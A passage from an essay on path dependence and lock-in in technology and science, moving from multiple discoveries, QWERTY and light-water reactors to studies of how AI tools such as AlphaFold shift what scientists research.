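| Chance of discovery per year | Still missing after 20 years | Years until discovery is as likely as not |
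|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

At the rates for ordinary papers, a dropped idea is more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades. For an important idea that attracts many researchers, Clancy uses an illustrative rate of 10 per cent a year, at which someone else would probably find it within ten years. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not.

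The same rates say something about order. Suppose that two discoveries become possible on the same day, and that one has a 10 per cent chance per year and the other 2 per cent. The first will come first about five times in six. Two independent runs of human history would therefore put them in the same order about 72 per cent of the time. If both had the same chance, the figure would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing. So an AI history could swap many pairs of this kind without differing from ours more than a second human history would. (Pairs that become possible decades apart, or where one depends on the other, would swap much less.)

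The calculation assumes that the chance of a discovery stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but almost nobody saw their importance until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results. Historians disagree about how independent the three were. A constant yearly chance would rarely produce a long gap followed by three discoveries at once. The chance probably rose over those years as biologists learned far more about cells and chromosomes. For other ideas, it may fall as researchers lose interest.

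Clancy also worries about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter thinks this may not be much of a risk, because his list includes such inventions and the rate of multiples is still high. He admits this is weak evidence, since he didn't separate those inventions from the ones people knew they wanted. The list also can't include an important invention that everybody has missed.

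Periods when scientists couldn't read each other's work provide a more direct test. The First World War split international science in two, and Clancy describes a study of the split by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike each year until the war ended. After that they stopped diverging, but they didn't fully converge again. Some of this may be due to the war itself, since the two sides had different shortages and military problems. Still, four years were enough for scientists with similar training to move toward different subjects.

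The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for longer. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans worked on comparatively little. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy adds that Soviet work doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics as a whole when it arrived, as neither the number of papers nor their citations changed much. Perhaps the most important results had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the best Soviet results that hadn't reached America had counterparts there, which would be a very good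 test of the date-shift view.

### Inventions that came late

Some inventions arrived long after people seem to have had everything they needed to make them. In 1817 Karl von Drais showed a two-wheeled machine that riders pushed along with their feet, but pedal bicycles became popular only in the 1860s. The pedals were cranks, which people had used for centuries. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* also mentions the cotton gin and the threshing machine, and sensibly points out that a late invention needs an explanation only if the delay was abnormally long.

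Whether a delay is abnormal should depend on how many people were looking. Suppose each inventor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of thinking of a particular machine. The average wait is then about a hundred years with 1,000 inventors and about one year with 100,000. A century's delay in the Middle Ages could therefore reflect the same difficulty as a year's delay now, and it needn't mean there was a hidden prerequisite.

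This makes the late inventions weaker evidence against the idea that technology follows one course, but the idea would then depend on there being many inventors to keep delays short. If AI added many independent researchers, inventions might come sooner after their prerequisites than they ever have, and chance would have less influence on their order. The researchers would have to be independent, though, because a thousand copies of one AI system that all try the same approach may be little better than one.

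### What the discoverers had in common

Kuhn attributed the near-simultaneous work of twelve scientists on energy conservation to what they had in common. After Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, laboratories across Europe could turn chemical action into electricity, and electricity into heat, light and motion. Engineers who wanted better steam engines had developed a way to measure work. Several of the twelve had also learned from a German philosophy of nature to look for one force behind all phenomena. With different instruments or a different philosophy, the same people might have found something else, or found energy conservation much later.

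The same is true of nearly all the evidence on multiples. The structural biologists used the same archive and mostly the same X-ray methods, and they competed to publish in the same journals. The inventors in Potter's list lived within 170 years of each other, mostly in a few countries that traded with each other. Multiples could be common because there is only one thing to find, or because researchers have read the same books and want the same things. Counting more multiples among similar people can't distinguish between these explanations, but the wartime evidence suggests that the second is at least part of the answer.

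Before Bell and Gray filed their patent papers for the telephone on the same day, each had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by giving each message its own musical tone. A device that sends many tones at once is already close to one that sends a voice. Their shared invention is good evidence of what two people will find if they start from the same telegraph and the same problem, but much weaker evidence of what a researcher that starts from somewhere else will find.

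## Do early choices fix later technology?

Bell and Gray started from the telegraph because it was the technology people used. Researchers mostly train on the tools in use and try to improve them, so what people adopt early can affect what researchers find later. If people could easily have adopted something else, research could have taken a different course, even if researchers who start from the same place would find the same things.

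Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on underlying conditions. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, where people keep choosing an option because it was adopted first, even if another would have worked as well or better.

### Two technologies and a queue

The standard model of lock-in is from the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose one technology, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

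With simple numbers, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters, the choices look like this:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | $10 + n_A$ | $8 + n_B$ |
| People who prefer B | $8 + n_A$ | $10 + n_B$ |

The first arrival follows taste. But someone who prefers B will choose A if $8 + n_A$ is greater than $10 + n_B$, which happens when A leads by more than 2. (At a lead of exactly 2, the technologies are equally attractive to that person, and we assume that taste decides.) So once A leads by 3, every later arrival chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same holds for B if B leads by 3.

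Lock-in takes nine adopters on average. The first adopter puts one technology ahead by 1. There is a one-in-four chance that the next two people share that adopter's taste, which raises the lead to 3 and locks the technology in. Otherwise one technology is again ahead by 1 after those two people, and the next two have the same one-in-four chance of causing lock-in. This takes four pairs on average, so the expected total is $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$ adopters.

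Each technology wins half the time, but not every adopter has the same influence. The technology the first person chooses wins two times in three. If the second person chooses it too, it wins five times in six. Anyone who arrives after lock-in has no influence.

The rule for breaking ties makes little difference. The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* breaks them at random, which would lower the average to about 6.3 adopters.

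In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur compares the process to drivers settling on a side of the road on an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side they use. Once slightly more people happen to drive on one side, the rest join them. An observer who knew everything about the drivers' preferences still couldn't predict which side they would choose, because it might depend on a dog running into the road.

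Small incentives can't reverse the outcome either. When A leads by 50 in the example, someone who prefers B still gets 48 more from A. A subsidy for B would have to exceed 48, and the amount needed grows by 1 with every new adopter.

### What the model needs

The most important assumption is that returns keep rising as more people adopt a technology. Without it, which technology came first would have no lasting effect on the market. If adoption made no difference to value, people would follow their own tastes and each technology would end up with about half the market. If adoption made a technology worse, the one that was behind would become more attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the good sites for dams.

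If returns rise and then level off, one technology can still win, but only if returns rise for long enough that a lead outweighs the differences in what people want. Suppose that only the first two adopters of each technology add to its value. Its bonus can then never exceed 2, which isn't enough to overcome anyone's taste, so both technologies survive. If the first twenty adopters add value, one technology will almost always have won before the bonus stops growing.

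The model also assumes that people can't delay their choice, that they ignore what later adopters will do, and that nobody owns either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attack these assumptions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, using another of Arthur's examples. The first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster with adoption. Everyone in the model chooses A, although B would be better if enough people chose it.

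Liebowitz and Margolis ask why nobody would notice this and profit from it. With 100 adopters, an owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract them, while an owner of A could afford only 1,450. The owner of B could therefore pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. This is a good reply when somebody owns the better technology and knows it will be better. It is less useful for new technologies, because many people usually have to develop and use B before anyone can tell how good it could become.

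Even if owners always correct mistakes, chance still plays a part in the first example, because A and B are equally good and neither owner can outbid the other by having a better product. Arthur's critics mainly defend markets against the charge of choosing badly, but the date-shift view requires the choice to be the same in every run of history, whether or not it is a good one.

### The keyboard

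The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters tended to jam, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys. Remington, a gun maker, took over production in 1873.

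The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no arms to jam and could use a keyboard their makers called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David explains this by the spread of touch typing, which began on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had. Other makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so the makers adopted Remington's layout. David thinks the industry standardised on the wrong system. As evidence, he reports a US Navy experiment in the 1940s in which retraining typists on a keyboard patented by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days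 of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the evidence. Their article in Reason magazine, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy study in more detail. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and became 75 per cent faster, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half by itself. According to a later expert on office machines, the experiment was run by Dvorak, who owned the patent.

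Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak's keyboard only about 2 to 6 per cent faster than QWERTY. If the true figure is 5 per cent and retraining takes 83 hours, as it did for the Navy's typists, someone who types eight hours a day would recover the time in about 220 working days. Someone who types one hour a day would need about seven years. Most people therefore have a fairly good reason to stay with QWERTY, though someone learning to type for the first time has less reason to choose it.

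QWERTY may not have been an accident. Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that it was a very good solution to the problem of jamming. He counted how often letters on neighbouring arms of an 1896 Remington come together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. This happens once every 860 words with QWERTY, but would have happened every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and every 14 with an alphabetical one.

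If Kay is right, rerunning history with the same jam-prone typewriter might have produced a similar keyboard, and typists would have been locked into it too. Lock-in alone therefore doesn't show that history could have gone differently. The early choice must also have been one that could easily have gone another way. Here that may have been the choice of typewriter, since some rival machines didn't jam.

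### Three kinds of path dependence

In their paper on path dependence, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people tend to confuse when they tell the keyboard story. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. Nothing is wrong with the result. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known that another option was better and had a feasible way to get it, but still ended up with the worse one.

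Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two weaker kinds are common but doubt that the third is. Their own example is the contest between Sony's Betamax videotape and its rival, VHS. They argue that the main difference was the size of the cassette. VHS cassettes were larger and could hold more tape, so they could record for longer at the same quality. Many people think instead that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck.

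Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of launching there in 1977. This is good evidence that a large enough advantage can beat an early lead, at least when most people haven't bought either product yet.

Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no case where this happened. But the volunteers had no factories to replace or years of training to abandon, which are the main reasons people give for lock-in outside the laboratory.

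First-degree path dependence is enough to challenge the date-shift view. If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, it would have been no great loss for either to win, but a history in which Betamax won would still differ from one in which VHS did. How much this matters depends on whether the winner affects what people invent next. A videotape format probably has little effect on later inventions, while a type of nuclear reactor may have a large one.

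### Reactors and submarines

Most nuclear power stations use light water, which is ordinary water, to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make a gas-cooled design the basis of nuclear power worldwide. But according to a history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, the last of these reactors was sold in 1967, and by the end of 1975 only Canada's heavy-water design remained a potential competitor to light water.

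The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), attributes the success of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. Power stations don't need the compact reactors that submarines do. But by the time electricity companies wanted reactors, engineers had years of military experience with light water, and each new plant added more.

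The case of light-water reactors fits Arthur's model better than the keyboard does, because engineers learn a lot from building and running reactors. It also shows how adoption affects discovery. Research on fuel, safety and materials focused on the design that people were building, so engineers learned far more about light-water reactors than about rival designs.

Cowan also says that people consider light water inferior to other designs. That is harder to establish, since nobody has built the rivals on a similar scale for a similar time, and an untried design can look better because nobody has yet run into its problems. And a navy's decision to build submarines isn't much of an accident, since the same military rivalry might have produced it in most runs of history.

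The losing reactor designs also stayed on record. Engineers at Oak Ridge in the United States ran a reactor with molten-salt fuel in the 1960s, and China started up a small one in 2023. A delay of more than fifty years can change the order of discoveries, but engineers were still able to return to the design.

### The hardware lottery

AI research may have its own example. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need a huge number of simple calculations that can be done at the same time, and ordinary processors did them one after another.

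The chips that could do this came from video games. Graphics processors (GPUs) calculate the colours of many points on a screen at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker mentions a 2012 project at Google that needed 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

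Later developments mostly fit her argument. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced networks that read a text one word at a time. It can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs well. By 2022, Nvidia was selling a chip with circuits designed to speed up transformers. Researchers had chosen a method that suited the existing chips, and chip makers then adapted their chips to it, so returns kept rising, as Arthur's model requires.

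New methods can still compete with the transformer, but they have to fit the chips people already have. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a network that handles long texts without comparing every word with every other. In 2024 they redesigned it to rely more on matrix multiplication, which GPUs do especially fast. Companies including AI21 and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers. This resembles the typewriter market, where rival makers survived for a while by offering the standard keyboard.

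Hooker's argument rests on history, and nobody has measured how well the neglected methods would work on chips designed for them. It is also unclear how much luck was involved. The laws of physics may make it efficient to do many simple calculations at once. If so, engineers would eventually have built chips that do this even without video games, and the games would have made neural networks succeed sooner without changing the course of AI.

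### Running history eight times

Keyboards, reactors and chips each have only one history, so we can't see how often a different option would have won. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with parallel histories. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked.

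Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads measured how much people liked each song when they didn't know what others thought. The website assigned everyone else at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The same songs ranked differently in different worlds. "Lockdown", for example, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. According to Watts, a song in the top five by independent choice had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five when people could see each other's choices. Quality still mattered a great deal, since luck alone would have given such a song about a one-in-ten chance, and it was rare for the best songs to do badly or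 the worst to do well.

Salganik and his colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the second, the website listed the songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. The most popular songs then took a larger share of the downloads, and it became harder to predict which songs those would be.

Lock-in could be stronger for technologies than for songs, because a reactor improves as more people build it, while a song doesn't improve as more people download it. But an engineer can test whether one battery holds more charge than another, and there is no such test for songs. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts showed visitors a false ranking that listed the least popular songs as the most popular. Many songs kept their false positions, but some of the best gradually recovered. If the quality of technologies is easier to judge, the better ones should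 recover faster than the songs did.

The Music Lab experiment is good evidence that popularity can reinforce itself and produce different winners from the same starting conditions. It doesn't show how often this happens with technology. At most, it suggests that if history were repeated, very good technologies would usually win, very bad ones rarely would, and the winner among several decent options could easily change.

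### Did policy choose solar power?

Governments deliberately gave solar power an early lead. In 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years. Demand rose, Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories, and solar panels became one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Did governments change the course of energy technology, or did they only bring forward cheap solar power that was coming anyway?

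The usual evidence that they made a difference is the learning curve, the fall in price with each doubling of shipments that Sandberg reports. If $x$ is the total shipped so far, the price is

$$P = P_0\, x^{-b},$$

where $b$ is about 0.32 for a fall of 20 per cent per doubling. On this account, buying panels makes later panels cheaper.

But suppose the total shipped grows by 40 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. The price then falls by about 10 per cent a year. The data would look the same if the price fell by 10 per cent a year regardless of how many panels anyone bought. In that case subsidies would have bought a lot of expensive panels without making later ones cheaper. We can't tell from a steady trend which account is right. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so falling prices cause some of the growth in shipments.

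François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) separated the effects of production experience and the passage of time on costs in American production during the Second World War. The government ordered military equipment because of the war, not because it had become cheap, and production rose and fell too abruptly to look like a steady trend. They found that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If solar power is similar, it would have become cheaper without government support, but more slowly.

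Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) used an engineering model to study the cost of making solar modules. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to private research, larger factories and learning by doing. Policies that expand the market can encourage all three. The model estimates how costs fell, but it can't show what companies would have done without those policies.

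The economist Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change explains how such policies could change the course of research as well as its speed. Researchers go where they expect the largest profits, which depend on prices, on the size of the market, and on how good the existing technology is. In a 2012 paper with Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, he applied this to clean and dirty energy. If dirty technology is ahead, researchers keep improving it, and it stays ahead. A temporary policy can redirect them, and once clean technology has caught up, they will continue to work on it without further help. (This requires clean energy to be a good enough substitute for dirty energy.)

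A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and clean technology 40, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 5 per cent a year while the other does not improve. If a government moves all the researchers to clean technology now, clean technology catches up in 19 years and the policy can end. If the government waits ten years while researchers keep improving dirty technology, the gap widens and the policy must last 29 years once it starts.

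The car industry provides evidence for part of this. Aghion, Hémous and three other economists (2016) collected patents from 80 countries and found that car companies patented more clean technology, such as electric motors, when fuel prices including taxes were higher. Companies that had mostly patented dirty technology in the past tended to continue with it. So both fuel prices and a company's past research affect what it researches next. The study can't show whether the extra clean inventions would otherwise have been made later or not at all.

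Policy probably brought cheap solar power forward. The first practical silicon cells date from 1954, satellites needed them from 1958, and sunlight is available almost everywhere, so someone would probably have made panels cheap eventually. But governments didn't bring other technologies forward by the same amount. Cheap solar panels arrived earlier relative to new kinds of reactor, for example, and now compete with them for investment. Bringing one technology forward can therefore change the order in which technologies arrive, and if returns keep rising, a temporary lead can become permanent.

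The same may have happened in solar power. More than nine-tenths of new panels use crystalline silicon, which benefited from decades of work on computer chips. Other materials work with a thinner light-absorbing layer, but their makers have to compete with a silicon industry that has had far more practice. It isn't clear whether silicon won because it is the best material, because manufacturers had the most practice with it, or both.

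### What AI changes

AI could weaken lock-in by making it easier to switch. It could translate old programs into new languages, design adapters between rival standards, or simulate a neglected reactor design before anyone builds it. In the example from Arthur's model, each earlier adopter of A adds 1 to the value of A and nothing to the value of B. If adapters gave each technology's users nine-tenths of the benefit of the other's adopters, the lead needed for lock-in would rise from 3 to 21, and the average number of adopters needed to reach it would rise from 9 to 441. With perfect adapters, there would be no lock-in.

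Acceleration makes lock-in before a trial is finished more likely only if adoption speeds up more than testing. Suppose one person adopts A or B each year, and a trial to find out which is safer takes five years. The chance that the market is still open when the results arrive is 56 per cent. If ten people adopt A or B each year and the trial still takes five years, the chance is about one in a thousand. If AI also made the trial ten times faster, the chance would be 56 per cent again. Adoption could plausibly speed up more than testing for software that spreads in days but has effects on people that take years to appear.

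AI may also make adopters more alike. When AI systems choose the tools, many of the choices may come from a few models with similar tendencies. If everyone in Arthur's model preferred A, the first person would choose A and so would everyone after. B would never get a user, even if it would have been much better after a hundred people had adopted it.

Lukas Twist and colleagues (2025) tested this with programming. They asked several language models to start projects where speed mattered and Python, a popular but fairly slow language, was a poor choice. The models still chose Python 58 per cent of the time and never chose Rust, a fast language suited to such work. The instructions didn't specify a language, and programmers who ask for Rust can still get it. But it could be harder for a new language to attract its first users when models choose the language than when human programmers do, because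 the models would have few examples of it to learn from.

So far, the measured gains from using AI to redesign technology have often gone to technology already in use. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs by generating and testing many versions, had sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23 per cent and a standard part of transformers by up to 32.5 per cent. An established technology has plenty of code to improve and tests to measure the improvement, and even a small gain saves companies a lot of money. The same system could reduce the disadvantage Hooker describes by writing fast code for unusual kinds of network, if someone chose to use it for that.

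Better designs also can't remove every cause of lock-in. At the start of 1886, most railways in the American South still used tracks three and a half inches wider than the standard track in most of the North. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway is more useful if its neighbours' trains can run on it, so no company gained much by changing alone. After months of preparation, the southern companies moved one rail inward along more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. The need for all the companies to change at the same time had held them back. They already knew which width they wanted and how to move a rail, so a cleverer engineer would have made little difference.

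## Does using AI change what scientists study?

A scientist can change research topics without waiting for others to do the same. If AI tools make some questions much easier to answer than others, scientists have a reason to move to the easier ones. People would still choose the questions, but they would choose different ones, so research would change course as well as speed.

### Forty-one million papers

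Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined whether using AI changes what scientists study. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them. A language model classified each paper by whether the research used AI, based on the title and abstract, and its results mostly matched those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI.

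They measured breadth by mapping the papers by topic, much as Sarica and Luo mapped patent terms, using 768 numbers to give each paper's position. They then drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, and measured roughly the diameter of the region each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered a region 4.63 per cent narrower than the typical batch of other papers. (On a flat map, a circle that much narrower has about 9 per cent less area.) AI papers were also more concentrated on particular problems. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

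Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. So individual scientists have little reason to avoid AI, even if narrowing is bad for science as a whole.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier paper cited each other 22 per cent less often when that earlier paper used AI. This suggests that many researchers follow up the same popular AI result without building on each other's work, which could mean more duplicated effort.

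### Did anyone change topic?

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. One geologist might have a million earthquake recordings and another three rare rocks. Machine learning is useful only for the recordings. If only the first geologist adopts it, AI papers in geology will cluster around earthquakes, although neither geologist has changed topic. Hao and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. A topic's funding and impact were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot.

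Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary. A paper's position depends on its text, so papers that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike even if one is about tumours and another about volcanoes. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show whether those cluster just as much.

A larger problem is that AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, and their narrowness doesn't make the rest any narrower. Science as a whole narrows only if the people who write AI papers would otherwise have worked on a wider range of topics, and comparing AI papers with other papers can't show whether they would have.

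Other measures are more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that use AI tend to be more novel, including in how they combine existing ideas, although this depends on how the researchers use it. The two findings are compatible, because a thousand papers could each apply a new algorithm to the same well-known disease, combining ideas in an unusual way while adding to a crowded topic.

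### What happened when AlphaFold arrived

AlphaFold provides better evidence on cause and effect because biologists got its predictions suddenly. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the first 365,000 or so predicted protein structures, covering nearly all human proteins. Economists can therefore compare research before and after the release, and compare proteins for which the predictions were more useful with those for which they were less useful.

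Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Predicted structures added little for proteins whose structures were already known from experiments, but gave new information about the rest. After the predictions were released, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, excluding papers that report structures.

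One of their examples is fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that eggs need a protein called Bouncer on their surface, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported this.

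The shift is real but modest. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins had an experimental structure, but each of these had 9 to 18 times as many papers as a typical unsolved protein. A 20 per cent rise in papers on unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones, would therefore move only about four papers in every hundred to unsolved proteins. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, although that result is noisy and drug companies don't publish much of their work.

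Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found almost the opposite in experiments to determine protein structures. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with usable confidence. After the release, a protein that AlphaFold fully covered got 41 per cent more new experimental structures than expected with no coverage. For proteins that already had a structure, the increase was 64 per cent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and a larger share of them were close relatives of proteins already solved.

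The content of the experiments changed too. Structures that showed a known protein in a new shape rose by 41 per cent, while structures with a fold that nobody had seen before fell by 62 per cent.

These results make sense together if the two groups of biologists want different things from AlphaFold, so that it broadens one group's research while narrowing the other's. Someone who wants to know what a protein does can start from its predicted shape, so unsolved proteins become more attractive to study. A structural biologist gains less from being the first to determine a shape that AlphaFold has already predicted, but can use the prediction to study how the protein moves or binds to a drug.

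The narrowing is the less certain of the two findings. The 62 per cent figure compares proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, so it doesn't mean that biologists as a whole found 62 per cent fewer new folds. Mohnen and Gans also found signs that the number of first structures of unsolved proteins was already falling before AlphaFold. Before adjusting for other differences between proteins, they found that total experiments had risen most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts worst. They attribute this partly to better electron microscopes, which helped most with large proteins and those in cell membranes.

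Hill and Stein used the same archive of structures and found that biologists solved structures at about the same overall rate as before, and that the average AlphaFold confidence score of the proteins they chose hardly changed. They also cite a study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from the best-predicted proteins, which is hard to reconcile with a 41 per cent increase.

Even so, some biologists now study proteins they would otherwise have left until later. Without AlphaFold, somebody would probably have connected the protein Tmem81 to fertilisation eventually, but perhaps after biologists had made discoveries about many better-known proteins.

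### Staying within the tool's range

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents a model in which AI first makes scientists less ambitious and then, as it improves, more ambitious. Questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. If doctors know what a drug does at 10 milligrams and at 50, an AI system can work out what it does at 30, but not at 100. In the model, AI perfectly answers any question between two known points that are no more than $X_A$ apart, and doesn't help with any other question.

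The people who use AI in this model are decision-makers, such as the doctors. Scientists care about it only because their rewards depend on how useful their discoveries are. Without AI, a discovery at distance $d$ beyond existing knowledge is worth

$$d - \frac{d^2}{6q},$$

where $q$ is the most uncertainty that decision-makers will accept before they refuse to act. (The formula holds up to $d = 3q$, the furthest a scientist would go.) The subtracted term is the cost of uncertainty about the questions in between. If $d$ is no greater than $X_A$, AI removes that uncertainty and the discovery is worth the full $d$.

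Suppose that $q = 1$ and that research costs almost nothing. Scientists then make these choices:

| Range of the AI ($X_A$) | Distance scientists choose | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scientists ignore an AI system with a range of 1 because it isn't worth adapting to. Once the range passes 1.5, they do better by going exactly as far as the AI can handle. With a range between 1.5 and 3, they go less far than they would have without AI, and above 3 they go further. Both thresholds change when research is more expensive. Above a certain cost, scientists ignore AI until its range is long enough that they go further with it than without it, so it never narrows their research.

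If AI has a range of 2, scientists make discoveries at 2, 4 and 6. Without AI, they would have made them at 3, 6 and 9. They would never have had the same set of discoveries without AI, so the view that AI changes only the dates of discovery fails. The change isn't necessarily a loss, because AI can now answer every question from 0 to 6. Gans considers the shorter steps efficient.

The model leaves out AI that helps scientists make the discoveries. It also fits AlphaFold less well than it appears to. Gans uses AlphaFold as an example of a tool that works between known points and becomes unreliable far from them. But in the later study, Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold's coverage of a protein was almost unrelated to its distance from the nearest solved one. Coverage depended more on how many related protein sequences biologists had collected, so a biologist couldn't extend AlphaFold's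 range much by solving a protein at just the right distance from those already solved.

### Reaching for distant ideas

In the model of Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI helps the researchers themselves. Firms innovate by combining existing ideas, and they choose how far apart those ideas are. Distant combinations are worth more when they succeed, but they succeed less often. The basic rate of discovery at distance $d$ is

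$$p(d) = p_0 \exp\left(-\frac{\beta d}{\lambda_0 + \lambda\alpha}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that AI performs and the other symbols are constants. As $\alpha$ rises, distance matters less. With the model's baseline values ($p_0 = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 1$, $\lambda = 2$), automating half the tasks multiplies the rate by about 1.6 at a distance of 1 and by about 4.5 at a distance of 3.

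Beyond some level of automation, however, competition can outweigh AI's help and push firms back toward safer combinations. An innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation, and AI helps rivals too. If firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a monopoly is worth 6.7 years of profit when a rival succeeds about once every ten years, but only 1.8 years when a rival succeeds about once every two. A distant combination also opens up more possibilities for others, which attracts more rivals and shortens the monopoly further.

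In the baseline simulation, firms begin to pull back when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks. With other values for three of the constants, they begin at about 25 per cent.

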